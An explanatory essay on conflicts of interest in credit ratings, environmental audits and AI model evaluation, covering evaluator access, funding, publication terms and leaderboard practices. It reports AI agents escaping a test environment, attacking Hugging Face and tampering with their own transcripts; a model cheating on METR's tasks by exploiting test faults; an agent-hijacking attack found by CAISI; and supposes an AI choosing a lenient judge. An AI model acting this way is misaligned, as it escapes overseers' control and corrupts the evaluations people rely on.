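Egan-Jones, a small American rating agency, charged investors, so it could show that S&P's ratings were too high without competing with S&P for issuers' fees. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating* (Xia, 2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began covering it.

S&P's ratings improved, responding more to changes in a company's credit risk, and the market reacted more strongly when S&P changed them (CFA Institute, summary of *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating*, 2014). This was probably because S&P did not want to look slow or generous beside an agency that had no reason to please the company.

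Becker and Milbourn found nearly the opposite, and the difference between the two rival agencies may explain why. A company that disliked its rating from S&P could take its business to Fitch, but it could not do the same with Egan-Jones, whose customers were investors. More competition may therefore make assessors more lenient if they compete to please the firm they assess, and more careful if some of them work for somebody else.

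Xia's result has other possible explanations. Egan-Jones may have started to cover companies just when investors were becoming worried about them, and S&P would probably have looked at those companies more closely anyway. S&P's analysts may also have done better partly because they had more information. According to *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure*, managers volunteered more bad news after Egan-Jones began to rate their companies, especially where other agencies tended to inflate ratings.

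A 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, gives some support to the idea that fees affect ratings. It looked at companies rated by both an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The difference between the two ratings was larger where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

### Investors can want high ratings too

Investors who pay for ratings can still benefit from inaccurate ones. Insurance companies, for example, have to hold more capital against bonds with worse ratings. If two bonds have the same rating but one pays 6 percent and the other 5 percent, an insurer can earn more on the first without holding any more capital. The insurer therefore benefits when an agency gives a good rating to a risky, high-yielding bond.

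Egan-Jones may have done such favours. American insurance regulators use its ratings to work out how much capital insurers need. *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2022) reports that Egan-Jones gave more favourable ratings to bonds with higher yields, and that the pattern was stronger for the kinds of bonds insurers usually buy.

Other subscribers may want a rating to fall, since a downgrade benefits investors who have bet against a company's bonds and hurts those who own them. In January 2013 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, penalised Egan-Jones for false statements in its application for official recognition. The agency had claimed not to know whether its subscribers owned particular securities or had bet against them, but its staff did know in some cases, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit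 Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) recounts. That knowledge would have allowed Egan-Jones to change a rating to help a subscriber, though the case does not prove that it did.

Investors who already own a bond also dislike downgrades, whoever pays for the rating. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes the remark that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends."

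Who pays a rating agency does not seem to determine, alone, how strict or accurate its ratings are. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which charges investors, with three agencies that charge issuers, and found that Egan-Jones was not consistently stricter or more accurate. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Egan-Jones did change its ratings more often and was less likely to cut one by several notches at once.

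This comparison is consistent with Xia. If Egan-Jones made S&P more careful, S&P's present accuracy may be partly due to its rival, and would not show how S&P would behave without it. But the comparison does suggest that changing who pays the agencies would not be enough to make ratings accurate. In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) accepts that issuers' shopping leads agencies to inflate ratings, but argues from a historical test that removing this incentive would not by itself make ratings accurate. The Gujarat trial fits his argument, since it also used backchecks and, later, bonuses to make the assigned auditors careful.

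Investors who pay for ratings also have a practical problem, because once an agency has told its subscribers about a rating, others can find out and use it without paying. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) presents a model in which investor-paid ratings are more accurate, but this free-riding helps to keep them from taking over the market. The model also implies that such ratings make society worse off, because two agencies end up doing the same work. It does not seem to include the improvement in S&P's ratings that Xia found, which would be a benefit of having the second agency.

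The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends issuer-pays, arguing that it gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This shows that the agencies could tell safer securities from riskier ones, but not that the AAA ratings were deserved, since an agency that raised every rating by three notches would still have the securities in the right order.

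### What lawmakers changed

Legislators and regulators have mostly left issuers free to choose and pay their rating agencies, and have tried to limit the damage in other ways. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the agencies that required issuers to pay upfront. Bolton and colleagues' model supports upfront payment, but an agency that has already been paid may still want the issuer's next deal.

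The SEC tried to encourage ratings from agencies that the issuer had not hired. Its Rule 17g-5, as amended in 2009, requires the arranger of a mortgage security or similar product to post the information it gives its hired agency on a password-protected website. Other registered agencies can use that information to publish their own ratings, which might show that the hired agency's rating was too generous. This resembles the pressure that Egan-Jones put on S&P. But few agencies have done so, because rating a complex security is expensive and nobody pays for a rating they didn't request. An agency that criticises an arranger's deal may also hurt its chances of being hired for the next one.

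In 2010, U.S. Senator Al Franken proposed a board, under the SEC and with investors in the majority, that would assign a rating agency to provide the first rating of each new structured security. Issuers would still have paid, and could have bought more ratings elsewhere, but they could no longer have avoided a strict agency altogether. The Senate voted for the proposal, but the final Dodd-Frank Act instead told the SEC to study the matter and decide whether such a system was needed. The SEC's staff reported in 2012 and the SEC held a public discussion in 2013, but it never created the board.

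A board of this kind would have been harder to run than the scheme in Gujarat. An engineering college can measure a plant's waste water again ten days after the auditor's visit and learn whether the auditor was honest. Nobody can check an AAA rating that quickly, because defaults may take years to appear. Even then, a bad year for the economy can make a careful agency look careless. The board would have needed some other way to judge agencies, or it would have guaranteed work to good and bad ones alike.

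The European Union chose rotation, which makes issuers change rating agencies regularly so that no agency can count on keeping a client. The European Commission proposed it in 2011, but the 2013 law applies it only to re-securitisations, which are securities made from other securities, as many CDOs were. An agency can generally rate new re-securitisations based on the same originator's assets for no more than four years. Few were sold after the crisis, and EU law has banned most new ones since 2019, so the rule has covered almost nothing. Rotation also leaves the issuer free to pick the next agency, as Gujarat's three-year limit did with auditors.

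American lawmakers had considered requiring companies to rotate their auditors a decade earlier. Three former SEC chairmen supported the idea during the debate on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, according to Duflo and colleagues, but Congress did not adopt it. The act created a body to inspect auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to their clients, but companies kept the right to choose their auditors.

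Gujarat's Pollution Control Board approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which had helped to pay for the trial. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plants nor the board's officials can influence the choice. Plants again pay for their audits, at a set price, whereas in the trial the money came from a central pool. The trial cannot show how much that difference matters.

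India's national government adopted part of the idea in its Environment Audit Rules, issued on 29 August 2025. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules provide for random assignment and bar auditors from projects in which they have a personal, financial or professional interest. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that the rules are unclear about who has authority over what and provide too little transparency. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* recommends paying auditors from a central or pooled fund, so that none depends directly on the firm it audits. It also recommends that regulators repeat some audits, with more checks where the risks are greater.

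## How AI developers choose their evaluators and auditors today

AI developers mostly decide for themselves who tests their models, much as plants in Gujarat once hired their own auditors. But one of the best-known evaluators, a nonprofit called METR that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, does not take their money. It relies mainly on donations, though it accepts free use of developers' models. It also depends on developers for access to unreleased models, internal records and staff, and a developer that disliked its findings could stop providing these.

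METR now refuses donations from anyone who works at a leading AI company. Barnes wrote in an earlier post, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had commissioned outside tests of its o3 model and worked with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Apollo looks for signs that a model would secretly work against its developer. Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, tests models' hacking skills. OpenAI gave its assessors early versions of o3 and the versions it was considering for release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes such work as open-ended testing in which outside teams use their own methods. This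 gives evaluators some freedom, but OpenAI still decides whom to invite and which models to share.

### Government testers

Two government bodies also test models before release, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Taxpayers fund both, so neither depends on fees from developers, but developers can decline to take part. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI calls its agreements with both bodies voluntary. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI Commits to Pre-Release Federal Model Review Under June 2 Executive Order* (2026), OpenAI also said in June 2026 that it would let federal agencies assess its models before release under another voluntary scheme.

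This work is partly a service to the developer. When CAISI's predecessor signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, NIST, its parent standards agency, said it planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's staff at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, the attack worked about half the time.

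OpenAI published this result itself. A developer has good reason to want a strict tester for flaws it can fix before criminals find them, but less reason to want one whose findings might delay a profitable model or attract a lawsuit.

UK AISI's access has also depended on the American government. TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block on giving American models to the institute, which allowed it to test them early again. An evaluator that takes no money from developers can therefore lose access for reasons unrelated to its findings.

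### What evaluators could publish before the summer of 2026

METR did not always describe its work as auditing. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that its early tests for Anthropic, OpenAI and others had been informal pilots and that it did not yet have formal arrangements or access commitments.

METR's right to publish has varied between projects. In 2025 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR disclosed this at the top of the report and added that none of the other reports on its website had needed such approval. METR (2025) received internal documents and interviewed key employees for its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report.

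In early 2026 METR tried assessing several companies at once. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the notes a model writes while working on a problem. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

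A statement like that is useful, but readers have to take METR's word for it. Sometimes METR gives readers less assurance than this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses part of Anthropic's February risk report, which relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

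Confidentiality is part of what METR offers developers in return for access. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes giving each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and letting only the researchers working on an evaluation see what the model writes.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published in August, gives the results and an unusually full account of the terms of the investigation.

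OpenAI limited the investigators to events from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The investigators were not to look into earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal inquiry or its planned fixes. Greenblatt's (2026) post about the investigation lists OpenAI's safeguards among the excluded subjects. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

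METR thinks a full inquiry would go much further and could take weeks or months. It would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's fixes dealt with the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company had planned a two-day visit at the end of July, but invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the third visit. By then they had over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, far too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they called unreliable.

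METR took no payment for the investigation, but used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

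In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues describe a pressure unrelated to fees. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they write that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and praise OpenAI for answering questions and sharing more data when asked.

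This resembles the motive behind rating catering, except that METR wanted to protect future access for itself and other researchers, not future income. The footnote does not show that the findings were too kind, and the report is unflattering to OpenAI, since it describes about 700 agents joining an attack and some of them tampering with their own transcripts. But a reader cannot tell which judgement calls would have gone differently if METR had not needed OpenAI's goodwill.

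OpenAI published its own report the same day. The two reports ran to 37 and 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report in advance or check its claims. OpenAI thus had two outside reviews of the incident, but it chose both sets of reviewers and decided what each would cover.

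### The pledge to host evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same and spoke of "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

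Two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published, because they feared for their trade secrets. The companies and evaluators discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would protect secrets, but it would also tie the evaluator to a single company.

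Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators already known to it controlled their own methods and conclusions. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and was not asking to approve the full text.

Both positions leave room for dispute, because the facts a company most wants to keep secret can be the ones needed to judge how risky a model is. For example, an outsider checking whether training taught a model to deceive may need details of the training that a rival would want.

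More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter from evaluators. Its minimum conditions were that evaluators control their own findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation.

### Anthropic's three levels of access

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can demand redactions in a few predefined categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

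METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the middle level see less than METR but can also publish without permission, subject to similar redactions. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after that review.

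A developer can sensibly start with little trust, since a careless evaluator could leak dangerous information. But SecureBio knows that Anthropic will decide whether to promote it after reading its work. An evaluator in that position has a reason to be agreeable even if nobody asks it to be.

Anthropic compared its access scheme for METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison is fair when it comes to access, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and devised the levels of access.

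Anthropic says that a good evaluator needs expertise, enough access, freedom to publish, and financial and operational independence from the company it assesses. Its first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, a large consultancy whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Accenture fits the independence condition poorly. Anthropic pays it directly and has run a joint business group with it since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. The evaluators' public letter opposed such ties because an embedded evaluator that gets other significant business from a developer could lose that business as well as the evaluation fee.

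### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a research lab, will examine OpenAI's own safety tests. Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of models.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the terms of Apollo's work at OpenAI. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. It will check four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers, and that OpenAI would notice if a model reasoned about doing so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

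Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say that it refused. The rule should prevent Apollo from publishing gossip or misunderstandings, but it also means that a problem an employee reports to Apollo can't go into the report without OpenAI's agreement, unless there is other evidence.

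| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | About as much as Anthropic's own risk teams, with a few exceptions | Its own findings, with narrow redactions that it can criticise |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report and related information | Only what Anthropic approves |
| METR at OpenAI | Models, tests and monitoring records from one large training run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
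| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records, and approved employees | Two reports, after redactions and with limits on what employees said |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, and OpenAI's safety tests and their results | Findings, but none about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

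METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, including incidents inside OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's actual task was narrower. METR will study misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, and will set its own priorities within that run.

Critics doubted that this amounted to employee-like access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complaining that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)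 adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessors' teams.

OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI tied the programme to its commitments under an accord with the White House. Under that accord, OpenAI committed to less than Altman had promised.

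A dispute over three dismissals made the limits on conversation look worse. In October OpenAI fired three safety employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

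### Shopping and the opportunity to shop

OpenAI and Anthropic have more control over their evaluators than any American bank has over its examiners. They choose which organisation evaluates them and what it evaluates, and OpenAI can often also choose the individuals. But regulator shopping also requires a motive, such as the one shown in Countrywide's emails about the Office of Thrift Supervision. No similar evidence has become public about an AI developer's choice of evaluator.

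Some public evidence counts against the idea that AI developers simply shop for lenient evaluators. OpenAI signed up METR again less than three months after its report on the Hugging Face attack. METR has also questioned the methods behind an Anthropic risk report, though it agreed that the risk was low. It still has deeper access at Anthropic than any other evaluator. Neither company appears to have replaced a harsh evaluator with a gentler one in these disputes.

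Developers may even want METR because it is known for its independence, just as some founders of new banks want a strict regulator to improve their reputation. A respected evaluator is worth more to a company under public pressure. This gives METR some bargaining power and may help explain why Anthropic became more flexible in October. But the public may notice METR's name and overlook the scope of its work, so a developer that can narrow the questions an evaluator examines has less need to find a lenient one.

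Reuters and the evaluators themselves have documented bargaining over terms, which can weaken an assessment even when the evaluator is strict. For example, METR may examine one training run thoroughly and honestly report that it found little wrong, but miss a worse problem in a run that OpenAI did not offer.

Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but an assessor whose owners might one day sell to the company it assesses has a conflict of interest that METR, as a nonprofit, does not have. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks much like contract work.

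### Who picks the auditor under the new laws and accords

On 29 September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The one-page accord is voluntary and does not specify how the reviews should work. Each company therefore picks its own auditor, and nobody licenses the auditors.

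Some American states have gone further. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Compulsory audits stop developers from avoiding scrutiny altogether, but Gujarat's compulsory audits failed while plants hired and paid the auditors. California's AB 1405, as legislators debated it in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken reports of misconduct. Enrolment can help to exclude bad auditors, but developers can still choose the most lenient of those who remain.

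The first version of California's SB 813, also from 2025, came closest to giving AI developers the choice of regulator that American banks have. The state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers against them. Certification would have been voluntary, and would have given a developer a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by its AI. Several private regulators could have competed for developers, and each developer would have had a strong incentive to seek the easiest certificate that still protected it in court. The attorney general could have withdrawn approval from a lax body, so the rigour of certification would have depended heavily on how closely the state supervised these bodies.

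Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of some high-risk systems, such as certain systems that identify people by their faces, may have to have an outside organisation called a notified body check that the product meets the rules. National authorities approve these bodies, but the developer can generally choose among them. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the developer has no choice, and a public authority does the check. Developers of most other high-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses do the check themselves.

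Notified bodies have no such role for general-purpose models like GPT-5. The Act requires developers of the most powerful ones to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, under the supervision of the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. Unlike an American bank, a developer under these rules cannot pick a different supervisor. METR has a small paid contract to advise the AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI, so it helps a regulator of companies whose cooperation it needs.

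The EU's code of practice gives developers of general-purpose AI models a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their most powerful models, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation in some cases, such as when a model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or when they looked early enough and still found no suitable evaluator. Developers search for evaluators themselves, and the code has no system for licensing evaluators.

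Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which includes the commitment on outside evaluators. Meta is not bound by that commitment, but the AI Office still supervises it under the Act. It has to show by other means that it complies, and may face more questions as a result. Unlike Countrywide, which got a new supervisor, Meta only chose a different way to satisfy the same one.

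A developer can also try to change which government makes the rules. In October 2026 Anthropic faced criticism over a leaked draft of a federal bill that it had shared with Congress. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that the draft would have overridden much state law and was stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the bill it was based on, the Frontier Act. A single set of national rules would be simpler for a company that operates nationwide, and Countrywide publicly made the same argument for having a single regulator. But Congress can refuse to pass a new law, and lobbying for one is slower and more visible than changing a charter.

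## When a developer or an AI system can pick its test or its judge

A developer that cannot find a more lenient evaluator may still be able to take the same test several times and publish only its best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely quote their rankings when they launch a model, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

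### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Singh and colleagues analysed about two million of these comparisons. They found that some developers entered unreleased models under code names, saw how each scored and then chose which to release. Between January and March 2025 they identified 27 such models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from universities. They could not see these models' scores, so they could not work out how much Meta gained.

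The researchers entered some of their own models to estimate the possible gain. Two identical copies of a small model scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. But each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points or more either way, so even the larger gap could be partly due to chance.

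The paper also describes a simulation, but reports its result inconsistently. It gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. These can't both be right, because testing more versions should increase the gain.

LMArena, the site's operator, rejected the simulation. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the gain depends on how widely the versions' scores vary, and that Singh and colleagues chose this spread arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes came in.

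LMArena's estimate covers only the advantage that comes from luck. If a version came first because a few voters happened to like it, later votes will lower its score, but they will not remove an advantage that comes from real differences between versions. LMArena sees no harm in that, since a good test should help developers find their best model. This is reasonable as long as the version that wins votes on the website is also the most useful one elsewhere.

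In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the operator said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised for human preference and should have made this clearer. The operator then added the version Meta had released to the public. More votes on the customised version would have made its score more precise, but users still would not have known how good the public version was.

Private testing also gives developers data. By entering three versions instead of one, Singh and colleagues collected more than three times as many of the site's questions. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena objected that this test uses 500 fixed questions and an automated judge, so the result may not hold for human voters.

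Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of Singh's co-authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its main product. LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for.

Small leads on a leaderboard may be statistically unreliable even without private testing. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) studied the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on fixed questions. They compared each of 394 models with the one ranked just below it and found that 391 of the leads were too small to be reliable. Private testing could matter a great deal for the other three. In one edition of the leaderboard, the third-placed model's lead would no longer be reliable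 if its developer had secretly tried three versions.

Yang and Chen also show that counting versions can exaggerate the problem, because versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Depending on how similar they are, 27 versions offer only as much scope for luck as 5 to 19 unrelated models. Some luck remains even if every developer enters only one model. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, point out that top leaderboard scores tend to be too high, because a model in first place is likely to have been lucky as well as good.

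### New rules and paying customers

In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 people had voted after the release. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) applies a similar label to any model that a developer has tested anonymously, but requires only "enough" new votes to remove it.

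The company, now called Arena, later dealt with the Llama 4 problem more directly. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a score listed before a model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will finish the test and publish the score.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets developers test several unreleased models, see the results privately and withdraw any models they don't like. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit on the number of versions tested at a time, for example three, and for permanent publication of every score. Bolton and colleagues' model supports publishing all ratings in the credit rating market.

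Arena also has a new reason to keep developers happy, because in September 2025 it began selling detailed evaluations to them and other businesses. By December these sales were running at $30 million a year, according to The Next Web. Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that they had passed $100 million. When the company launched the service, it promised to evaluate all public models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest".

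This resembles when rating agencies began to charge issuers, but Arena has less control over its verdicts than a rating agency does. The public casts the votes, and Arena decides how to count them and what else to measure. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena changed its score for how well models respond to correction in September 2026. The score had rewarded models only for fixing mistakes after a user complained, and Arena revised it to also reward them for getting things right the first time. Arena noted that the newest leading models need fewer corrections. The change therefore helps the kind of company that buys Arena's evaluations, but it also fixes an obvious flaw and Arena explained it publicly, so it is not evidence of catering to those companies.

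### One model, two scores

A score also depends on how the assessor runs the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. An AI model plays through a harness, which is software that passes moves between the model and the game and controls what the model can remember.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every developer's models and lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The other uses the developer's own memory system, which for Astra keeps earlier reasoning and summarises long games. Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the other, though the two scores came from different settings for how much it reasons.

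| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory system |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Before Astra's release, OpenAI had argued for its own settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the standard harness and 38.3 percent with OpenAI's settings. The paper argues that the standard harness discarded the model's earlier reasoning after each move, and that OpenAI's products do not do this.

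Both harnesses are defensible. A customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's memory system wants to know how the two perform together, while someone comparing Astra with a rival needs both tested the same way. This is not rating shopping in the strict sense, because the same organisation ran both tests, published both results and labelled them clearly.

But OpenAI chose which result to advertise. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9 percent near the top. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, news coverage widely compared that figure with the 7.8 percent GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with the standard harness. The Next Web admits it made the same mistake. Full publication lets a careful reader correct such a comparison, but the better number can still spread.

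### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test or breaking the rules of a task. METR caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

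| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range the tests can measure reliably.

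OpenAI did not shop for a result here either, since METR decided how to count the cheating and published all three estimates. But the gap between the estimates shows how much room an assessor can have to please a client without inventing data. An evaluator could publish only one of the three and defend its choice on technical grounds.

A bank always prefers a rating of 2 to a 3, but an AI developer's preference is less obvious. It may want a high score to impress customers and a low one to show that its model is not dangerously capable. METR concluded from other evidence, including test scores that OpenAI supplied, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

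### How automated judges differ

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers. If these judges differ in leniency or favour answers from models like themselves, a developer could gain by choosing the one likely to grade its model most favourably. So could an AI system that needed a second model's approval for its work and could choose which model to ask.

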